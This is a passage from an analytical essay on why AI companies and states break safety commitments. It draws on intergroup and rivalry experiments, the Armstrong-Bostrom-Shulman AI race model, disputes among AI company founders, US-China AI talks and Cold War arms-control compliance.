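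The defence that declarations set agendas is much weaker for anything that would restrain a company. If they do set agendas, later summits should move from naming risks to deciding what to do about them. Ministers attempted that step at Seoul, but their successors dropped it and turned to other subjects at the Paris and New Delhi summits. In September 2026, 22 leaders at the United Nations issued another declaration, which overlaps with the one from Bletchley almost three years earlier. Repetition has some value after so many changes of government, because a new leader who signs has at least accepted the promise in person. But leaders also get fresh credit for endorsing the same aims again, and attention moves away from who failed to act the first time.

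Governments have most reliably kept commitments that gave someone a specific task, such as writing a report, opening an institute or hosting a meeting, without requiring anyone to make concessions. A future summit could handle thresholds the same way by appointing a chair and a small staff to publish a proposal by a fixed date and record in it any disagreements between governments. Each government would then have to say publicly which thresholds it rejected, though it would not have to adopt any.

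## Do groups break agreements because they are groups?

The explanations so far treat a signatory as a single decision-maker that weighs gains and losses, or as an organisation whose parts fail to work together. Another explanation, the intergroup account, is that people who act for a group tend to favour their own side and distrust the other, even when they have no material reason to. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people divide money or play simple games with strangers.

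### Favouring one's own side

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues told boys aged 14 and 15 that they had been split into two groups by which of two painters they preferred or how they had guessed the number of dots on a screen. The researchers actually assigned the groups at random. The painter experiment used 48 boys from one state school in Bristol, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Social Identity Theory*. None of them knew who else was in his group, and none could award money to himself.

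Each boy then chose how many points to give an anonymous member of his own group and an anonymous member of the other. Suppose he could give his own group's member 11 points and the other boy 7, or give them 15 and 18. The second option gives both boys more, but only the first puts his own group ahead. The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the two groups' combined total.

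This finding has held up fairly well. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) cites a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism, to varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered. People discriminate more when they believe that they chose their group or that its members share a common fate, and less when experimenters emphasise equality. But most research on the effect has used university students in rich countries.

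Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates the desire to help one's own group from the desire to hurt another. In two groups of three, each player can keep tokens or put them into either of two pools. Suppose a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. In either pool, it pays 1 to each member of the player's own group, so the player gives up 2 and the group receives 3. One of the pools also takes 1 from each member of the other group, so a player who only wants to help their own group has no reason to use it.

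Players put almost everything they contributed into the harmless pool. When members could talk among themselves beforehand, they contributed more to their own side but did not harm the other side more. Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties, who had real opponents. They added a version in which players could help the other group while helping their own. People were generally reluctant to harm the other side, but greater enmity made them less willing to help it. This may matter for promises to share information about risks, because a company can break those just by not helping.

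*In-Group Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. If choices follow a bell curve, a random decision towards an insider would be more cooperative than one towards an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference. The gap came from extra cooperation with insiders rather than hostility to outsiders. Researchers have much less evidence that people also go easier on insiders when they compete.

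Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also tested two theories of why people favour insiders. One is that group membership is part of a person's identity, and the other is that people expect insiders to return a favour. The gap between how people treated insiders and outsiders was 0.19 when one person divided money, but 0.42 when each person's payoff depended on what the other did. It was also larger when both people knew they were in the same group than when only one of them knew. This suggests that expected favours account for a good part of the favouritism.

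If so, other reasons to expect cooperation could partly replace a shared group. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* that people concerned about their reputation cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders. In the condition for compliance, such concern would raise R, the value a signatory places on keeping its word, whoever the other party is.

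### Groups and individuals in the same game

Other experiments compare how groups and individuals play the same game, usually the prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 such comparisons and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect and usually explain it by fear and greed. People expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals, so they compete first to protect themselves. People in a group are also more tempted to exploit a cooperative opponent, because fellow members support a selfish choice and the opponent cannot tell who made it.

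The effect was larger when members decided as a group, when the conflict of interest was severe, and when the two sides could talk freely. It was smaller when the researchers had the opponent reply in kind than when they had it always cooperate. So groups seem to restrain themselves more when exploiting someone has consequences. Few signatories of AI commitments have faced any consequences from the others, so in this respect their situation resembles that of the groups whose opponent always cooperated.

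How much people compete also depends on whether they face a group or an individual. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* compared all the combinations and found the most competition between two groups and the least between two individuals. When a group faced an individual, competition was in between, and whether the group or the individual was choosing made no significant difference.

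*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports an experiment on pressure from one's own side. In it, 236 women at the University of Southampton played one round of the prisoner's dilemma after talking with their opponent by video for a minute. Some played as individuals and others in three-person groups that would share their winnings. Some expected to discuss their decisions afterwards with the people on their own side, while others expected their choices to stay private. The table shows how often they competed.

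| | Expected to discuss the choice | Expected it to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Group members | 50% | 26% |
| Individuals | 14% | 17% |

Group members competed significantly more than individuals only when they expected to discuss their choice. About half of the group members in each condition thought their side wanted them to compete, but they were much more likely to compete when they would have to answer for their choice. In an earlier experiment by Pinter and colleagues, leaders who had to answer to their group also competed more than leaders who did not.

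Executives and boards differ from students, but executives answer to investors and staff, so the results on accountability may apply to them better than most of this research does. The effect of accountability depends on what the people executives answer to want. If a board clearly wanted its executives to keep safety promises, accountability should make them more likely to do so.

The evidence for the intergroup account is weaker when fear is the only reason to attack. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, gave each player 500 yen and a button. Pressing it first cost each person on the attacking side 100 yen and each person on the other side 400. If nobody pressed, everyone kept the full 500, so for a player with an even chance of being faster, attacking made sense only if they thought the other side was at least 40% likely to attack.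 Fear was clearly the main motive in an earlier version of the game, where nearly half of the players attacked an opponent who could attack them, but only one in 26 attacked an opponent who could not.

But groups were no more fearful than individuals. About 40% of individuals attacked other individuals, and three-person groups attacked other groups at almost the same rate. This comparison included only 50 individuals and 50 groups, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. Groups attacked lone individuals about twice as often, which nobody had predicted. One possible reason is that a successful attack on a group would have cost its three members 1,200 yen in total.

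Mifune and colleagues connect their result to an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma but not in three other games. Those three games, like the button game, had more than one stable outcome. The assurance game, in which each party would comply if it trusted the others to, also has more than one. If this pattern holds, acting as a group increases competition in a prisoner's dilemma but has little effect in an assurance game. The intergroup account would then do more to support competition as an explanation for broken commitments than to support mistrust between willing signatories.

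AI companies also deal with each other repeatedly, and groups seem to learn from repetition. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals. After each round, there was a 90% chance of another against the same opponent. That was high enough to sustain cooperation, since the minimum probability, (T − R)/(T − P), was (175 − 105)/(175 − 75), or 70%, with these payoffs.

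Teams cooperated slightly less than individuals at first, mainly because they feared that their opponents would not cooperate. With experience, they cooperated significantly more than individuals, and more steadily. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, the team stuck with its previous choice 87% of the time. Pairs in which one person decided everything for a silent partner behaved much like individuals, so the difference came from discussion rather than from having a teammate.

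Other economic experiments also do not find that groups behave worse than individuals. In *Is there no "I" in "Team"?*, Waichman and von Blanckenburg (2020) had teams and individuals play two companies choosing how much to produce. In the standard version of the game, their decisions were indistinguishable. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018), 95–100% of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round when opponents could talk without restriction. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that communication widens the gap, though the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say why. In *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, Kamei and Tabero found that teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when they could punish each other, because teams used punishment more effectively. The signatories of AI commitments have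 no comparable system of sanctions.

### Predictions for signatories

None of these experiments involved AI developers, so everything that follows about signatories is inference. Wang and colleagues studied AI companies, but they measured what the companies had documented, not how their staff viewed other groups.

If the intergroup account is right, signatories should break promises to outsiders more often than promises to insiders. Distrust should lead them to break agreements even when they gain nothing by it. And they should comply more when reminded of an identity they share.

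Being a group cannot easily explain why some signatories comply and others don't, because all of them are groups. The Seoul signatories that published a safety framework and those that did not were all companies or other organisations. Acting as a group could still make every signatory somewhat more likely to break its promises. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare the signatories with individuals who had made the same promises, and there are none.

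It is also unclear who counts as an insider. If the group is the company, it should keep its promises to its own staff most reliably, yet OpenAI reportedly withheld computing power that it had publicly promised to its safety researchers. If the group is AI developers in general, they should keep their promises to each other better than their promises to governments. The White House scores allow a rough comparison, because members of the Frontier Model Forum got credit for sharing information largely by belonging to the forum, while only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had given the government non-public information. This fits the prediction, but neither measure shows what companies share in private.

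A larger difficulty is that most AI commitments are not made between opposing groups. In 2023, companies made promises to the White House for the benefit of the public. A company that skips a safety test saves time and puts other people at risk, many of them its own customers. It can do this without seeing the public as an opponent. Experiments on dishonesty are a closer comparison than the prisoner's dilemma. When pairs of people could win more by lying about private dice rolls, they lied about as much with a partner from another group as with one from their own.

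The record contains plenty of evidence of distrust. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees in July 2026, said that competition discouraged any company from slowing alone, and Anthropic ties several of its promises to what competitors do. But a company that keeps working while others pause may also win customers, so its behaviour doesn't show whether its motive was fear or gain. The Seoul signatories that published nothing don't fit the prediction any better. They gained little by not publishing, and a published framework would hardly have exposed them to attack by a rival. A test would have to remove the danger and see whether the breaches stopped, as the researchers did when they took away one player's button. An agreement under which no company could get ahead during a pause would come close to such a test.

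Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored far higher than the other signatories on the White House commitments, which fits the prediction about shared identity. Regular meetings could have led them to see themselves as part of a responsible industry. But their greater resources and the forum's technical guidance are simpler explanations, and the scores don't show whether shared identity played a part. Comparing the same company's scores before and after it joined, excluding any credit for membership, would help.

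Signatories also have much more in common than the groups in most experiments. They hire from the same universities and from each other. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. Senior staff at competing companies signed the July letter together. If the intergroup account is right, these ties should reduce conflict between companies, but several of the most closely connected developers weakened their promises to pause. Close ties could also protect a company that breaks a promise, because people hesitate to criticise former colleagues or possible future employers.

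### Where group conflict could still matter

Safety and product staff at the same company may fit the account better. People usually choose to work on safety, and experiments suggest that people discriminate more in favour of groups they believe they chose. A product manager might suspect the safety team of exaggerating a risk to gain influence, while the safety team suspects the manager of rushing a launch to avoid a bad result. Each would then have a reason to tell the other less, and a promised test could suffer even though both want the model to be safe.

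However, employees of one company also have a strong common interest. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports that sets of three people competed more with other sets when the members of each set shared a common fate. Safety and product staff who own shares in the same company all benefit from its success, which should reduce conflict between the two teams but could make them more competitive towards other companies. To reduce the conflict without increasing that competition, a company could tie part of everyone's pay to meeting its safety commitments.

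Companies and regulators could also fall into a cycle of distrust. A company that expects officials to be hostile may disclose as little as it can, and the officials may then suspect it is hiding something. But the company can have good reasons for caution that have nothing to do with group psychology. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an admission could become evidence in a lawsuit. Distrust between groups would be a better explanation if a company withheld a finding even from officials who offered the same confidentiality and legal protection that a private evaluator does.

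Relations between national blocs most resemble the experiments, because each side may see the other as an opponent and has leaders who answer to their own public. Research on bargaining has found that representatives who answer to a constituency concede less and reach fewer agreements. American and Chinese leaders may therefore find it harder to agree on AI safety than their shared interest in avoiding an accident would suggest. The two countries also have real military and economic conflicts, which could make agreement harder even without any bias.

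Putnam's theory of negotiation makes a similar prediction, since a leader cannot deliver an agreement that voters or legislators reject. But in Putnam's theory the domestic opposition is real, whereas in the bargaining research representatives often assume that their own side wants them to be tough, and they may be wrong. Researchers could ask voters and legislators what they would accept and compare the answers with what negotiators expect. If negotiators consistently underestimated support for an AI agreement, that would be evidence for the intergroup account.

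## Rivalry between particular companies, leaders and states

Most of the group experiments used opponents with no shared past. But the leaders of AI companies know each other well, and several once worked together. The American and Chinese governments have been opponents for decades. Rivals with a shared history may want to beat one particular opponent, which is a different motive from wanting the prize or favouring their own side.

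Competitors want the same thing and don't mind which of the others goes without it, but a rival wants to beat a specific opponent because of their history, even when little is at stake. Suppose a company can release a model now and earn 4 while its rival earns 2, or first run the tests it promised, which raises public trust so that both earn 5. A company that cares only about its own earnings runs the tests. Now suppose it also counts each unit its rival earns as a loss of h to itself. Releasing early is then worth 4 − 2h and testing is worth 5 − 5h, so if h is above one-third, the company breaks its promise, giving up 1 unit of its own earnings to reduce its rival's by 3.

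### What makes a rival

For *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw studied US college basketball, where many pairs of teams have long records against each other. They asked student sportswriters to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their university's team saw every other team in its conference as a rival, and analysed ratings from 362 people at 71 universities. Players and coaches at 11 of the universities gave very similar answers.

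About 50% of the variation in the rivalry ratings came from the particular pairing of teams. Oregon State, for example, gave the University of Oregon the maximum of 10 but averaged 5.5 across all its opponents. Another 26% of the variation came from some teams attracting more rivalry than others, and less than 5% came from some teams feeling more rivalry towards everyone.

Rivalry was stronger between basketball teams that were close together, had similar status, had played each other often and had split their past games evenly. The long-run record predicted rivalry better than the previous three seasons did. This supports treating rivalry as separate from competition for the current prize, because a team that cares only about that prize should care little about old results. Rivalry had a small effect on play: when it was one standard deviation higher, teams blocked 4.5% more shots and scored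 1.2% fewer points per possession.

Several of these conditions hold among AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, sell similar products and have repeatedly overtaken each other. Kilduff and colleagues also suggest that rivalry is more dangerous where rules are unclear or nobody enforces them. Most signed commitments on AI have neither clear rules nor anyone to enforce them, whereas basketball has referees.

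### Rivalry and cheating

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people behave less ethically towards rivals than towards other competitors. The table gives the main result of each of its four studies.

| Study | Measure | Against a rival | Against another competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league, 2002–2009 | Yellow cards per match | 6.03 | 4.25 |
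| 65 students at Ohio State University | Lied to a student elsewhere for money | 50% | 12% |
| 88 adults playing car dealers online | Misled a buyer about another offer | 56% | 33% |
| 160 adults imagining a similar sale to someone they knew | Misled the buyer | 47% | 25% |

In the football study, the researchers counted two teams from the same city as rivals. The difference remained after they controlled for attendance, league position, the closeness of the match and how often each referee gave cards. Referees may still have been stricter in local derbies, which is one reason for the experiments.

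The Ohio State students could send a true or a false message to an unseen partner, and a successful lie would earn them 80 cents instead of 40. They were told that the partner came from the University of Michigan, their university's great rival, or from Berkeley or Virginia. Those paired with Michigan lied about four times as often as the others, and neither dislike of the other university nor the perceived stakes explained the gap. In the third study, the researchers described the buyer either as an evenly matched opponent of 20 years or as a newcomer. Sellers who faced the old opponent were much more likely to mislead in vague ways, such as calling a poor offer very generous, but they were not significantly more likely to invent a figure for their other offer.

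People in the fourth study said that beating a rival mattered more to their self-worth and status than beating other competitors, which made them focus on winning and care less about how they won. They did not feel more threatened by rivals, which distinguishes rivalry from the fear that drives some conflict between groups.

Using match records and a laboratory experiment, *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that rivalry also makes people take more risks. In a post for the London School of Economics, Kilduff and his co-authors suggested that reading a news article about a rival company may be enough to put people in a "win at all costs" mindset.

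These studies are good evidence that a shared history can make people cheat more, but the situations they studied differ from safety commitments. The victim was usually the rival, whereas a company that skips a safety test mainly endangers the public. In the experiments with real payments, lying was also profitable against every opponent, so the results show that people cheat more readily for gain when they face a rival, but not that they would cheat with nothing to gain. Kilduff and colleagues studied no for-profit companies, but they expect their results to extend to them because a few powerful people often set a company's strategy, which is certainly true of several AI developers.

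### A race in which teams mind who wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is small, a team can gain a large advantage by neglecting safety.
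- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success.

The team with the highest value of c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of precaution, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

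Two teams, A and B, compete with µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. If A lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5%, but one in ten of its wins ends in disaster. Whether the lower safety is worthwhile for A depends on e.

| Team A's choice, with B completely safe | A's expected payoff at e = 0.5 | A's expected payoff at e = 1 |
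|---|---|---|
| Complete safety (s = 1) | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Slightly less (s = 0.9) | 0.738 | 0.536 |

A does better by staying safe when enmity is moderate but by cutting safety when enmity is at its maximum, even though the technology, the prize for winning and B's behaviour are the same in both cases. B reasons the same way, and at maximum enmity both keep cutting safety until neither can gain by cutting further.

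To find that point, suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from another team is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ/(e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and µ = 1, they choose complete safety until e passes 0.5. At e = 1 they choose s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what each would get if both chose complete safety.

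The next table shows how the risk of disaster changes with more teams or more information, still with µ = 1.

| Case | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 60% | 80% |
| Two teams, all capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team has less chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking a risk. Information also makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when it is close, and the leader then has to give up some safety to stop the second team from overtaking it. All these risks fall if capability matters much more (a higher µ).

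When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The formula for this case needs some caution, because with two teams and µ = 1 it gives a one-in-three risk of disaster even at e = 0, when no team has a reason to cut safety.

The 2013 model's finding about information may also not apply to signed commitments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model have no agreement to monitor, while firms that have agreed to go slowly each need to know whether the other is doing so.

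Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But their measure of enmity, e, also includes the material loss from coming second. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second would have a high e even if it knew nothing about the winner. One can therefore split e into this material loss and an extra part that depends on who comes first. Suppose the material loss is 0.4. Two companies with no shared history and µ = 1 would then stay completely safe. If a bad history adds 0.2, e becomes 0.6, safety falls to 0.83 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 17%. If the material loss is already 0.9, the same history can add at most 0.1, because the model caps e at 1, and the risk rises only from 44% to 50%. Rivalry therefore adds most to the risk where the commercial stakes alone would not make companies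 reckless.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of competition, in which 338 people played two-player races. In each round, a player moved 1 step by a safe method or 1.5 steps by an unsafe one. The unsafe method also paid more, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

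The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had expected safer play at 90%. Attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe play either. In later, exploratory analyses, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

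The players in the experiment had no history as rivals, yet they took risks when others did and seemed to fear falling behind. An AI company speeding up after a competitor's release is therefore weak evidence of a personal or historical grudge.

### Founders and former colleagues

Several AI companies were founded partly in opposition to another AI company. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, after the two had helped found OpenAI, Musk wrote of Google's laboratory DeepMind that "if they win, it will be really bad news". Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

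Musk's sentence closely matches the racing model's definition of high enmity. But he objected to what he thought DeepMind's leaders would do with the technology, and someone with no grudge could object for the same reason. In the model, a leader who sincerely believes that a competitor would misuse powerful AI has the same reason to cut safety as one who simply hates to lose to that competitor.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and in February 2025 led a $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit that controlled it. Altman rejected the bid and offered to buy Twitter, Musk's social network, for a tenth of the amount. The next day he told Bloomberg that Musk was probably trying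 to slow OpenAI down and was obviously a competitor, and he attributed Musk's behaviour to insecurity.

Altman's two explanations correspond roughly to competition and rivalry, but an opponent's account is poor evidence of anyone's motives. The sequence of events doesn't establish the motive either. A businessman who wanted only to win the market might also sue the leading company, bid for it and call for a pause while he built his own, and someone sincerely worried about safety could have done much the same.

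Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In February 2026, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking the arrival of advertising in AI chatbots, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called them "clearly dishonest". Later that month, Amodei and Altman stood side by side on stage at the New Delhi summit but did not join hands when the other leaders did. Altman said afterwards that he had been confused about what was happening.

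Their companies nevertheless signed the same commitments at that summit. They had also cooperated on a more demanding task in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Even then, Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

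In September 2026, Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to pace frontier development, which also counts against a strong version of the rivalry explanation. Kilduff and colleagues suggest that rivals may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them, but these three men, who had long disagreed in public, endorsed a similar aim within hours. However, the endorsements required little of them, and Altman could have pledged to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators because he did not want to be outdone. In that case, rivalry would have strengthened a promise, at least when he made it.

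Companies may also cite their rivals to justify decisions they have already made. A company that wants to release a model early for the revenue can say instead that a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead. The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards in response to competitors apply to any competitor with a dangerous model, rather than to a particular rival. One would expect this if the companies cared about their market position, but lawyers would be unlikely to write a grudge into a policy even if there were one. Messages sent before a decision would be better evidence of a company's motives than explanations published afterwards.

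Rivalry is also a poor explanation for the neglect of promises that are easy to keep. xAI did not harm OpenAI by publishing its safety framework late, and Musk would have been in a better position to criticise Altman if xAI had published a stronger one first.

### The United States and China

States can arm against each other without any grudge. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that when a state acts to make itself safer, it often makes others less safe. They respond, and the first state then feels threatened. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may often meet the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

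The security dilemma and rivalry call for different remedies. Credible evidence that the other side has stopped should let a government slow down if it is racing out of fear, but the evidence gives it an opportunity to pull ahead if it mainly wants to beat that particular country.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Even if nobody is racing yet, officials who describe AI as a contest with one winner may treat caution as losing and foreigners as opponents, and so help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prefer governments to present AI as a shared project with shared risks. The Trump administration instead called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

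*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not bear to fall behind a rival. It also says a race would increase secrecy and make joint safety research harder. These are predictions, and officials who talk about a race may not be willing to take such a risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether racing would serve a state's own interests. They argue that supporters of racing, by treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect both the added risk of catastrophe and the likelihood that one state's racing will make the other race. If this argument is right, a government that races anyway has either misjudged its interests or wants something else, such as victory for its own sake.

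In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. They reached an agreement despite this difference, which suggests that neither side was looking for a reason to quarrel.

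By November the plans were somewhat more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had still not established the incident channel they had agreed on. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

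Bessent's stated aim, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", fits the security dilemma well. Trump gave a different reason in September, saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His remark doesn't show whether he wanted the economic and military benefits of leading or the satisfaction of beating China.

The agreement shows that rival states can still cooperate on some things. It is weaker evidence that either state would accept a burdensome limit, because neither has to slow down, reveal a model or admit an inspector. An alert channel is also useful to a government that is still trying to beat the other.

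### The Cold War as a test

The United States and the Soviet Union were about as hostile as two states can be without fighting directly, yet they agreed in 1963 to set up a similar channel, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. They also signed agreements that limited their weapons. If rivalry were the main cause of broken promises, we would expect them to have broken most of these agreements.

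The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept several arms control agreements that they could verify. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two states destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched.

The Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, a location the treaty did not allow. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Verification made the violation hard to maintain, though it did not prevent it.

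The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

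The same two rivals kept some agreements and broke another in the same period, so the level of hostility cannot explain the difference. Whether an agreement was verified fits it much better, but the agreements also differed in other ways. States probably agreed to verify the treaties they were most willing to keep, and a laboratory is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Verification also can't explain why the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, is not known to have broken the convention, even though it too could have hidden a programme.

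Rivalry may have contributed by making each side suspect the other of running a secret programme. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans had one until he visited their former sites in 1991. An inspection 15 years earlier might have removed this justification for the Soviet programme, or shown that it was only a pretext.

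### Observations that would point to rivalry

Explanations based on competition and on rivalry both predict that a company or state will hurry when an opponent is close behind. The observations in the table would help distinguish them.

| Observation | Why plain competition would not explain it | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory breaks a promise in a way that hurts one opponent but brings no gain | Someone who wanted only the prize would have no reason to do it | No known case |
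| A company relaxes its safeguards when an old opponent is ahead, but not when an equally strong newcomer is | Both threaten its sales equally | Nobody has measured this; the published clauses cover competitors in general |
| A company refuses a safety arrangement with one opponent and accepts the same terms from another | The costs and benefits are the same | No known case; OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
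| Messages from before a breach show that leaders wanted to beat a particular opponent, whatever the commercial result | Leaders could not have written them to excuse the breach | Not for any breach; the emails of 2015 and 2016 name Google and DeepMind but came before the commitments |
| A state gives up a treaty that benefits it because the treaty benefits its rival more | It would be better off keeping the treaty | No known case for AI, since the United States and China have no treaty that limits it |
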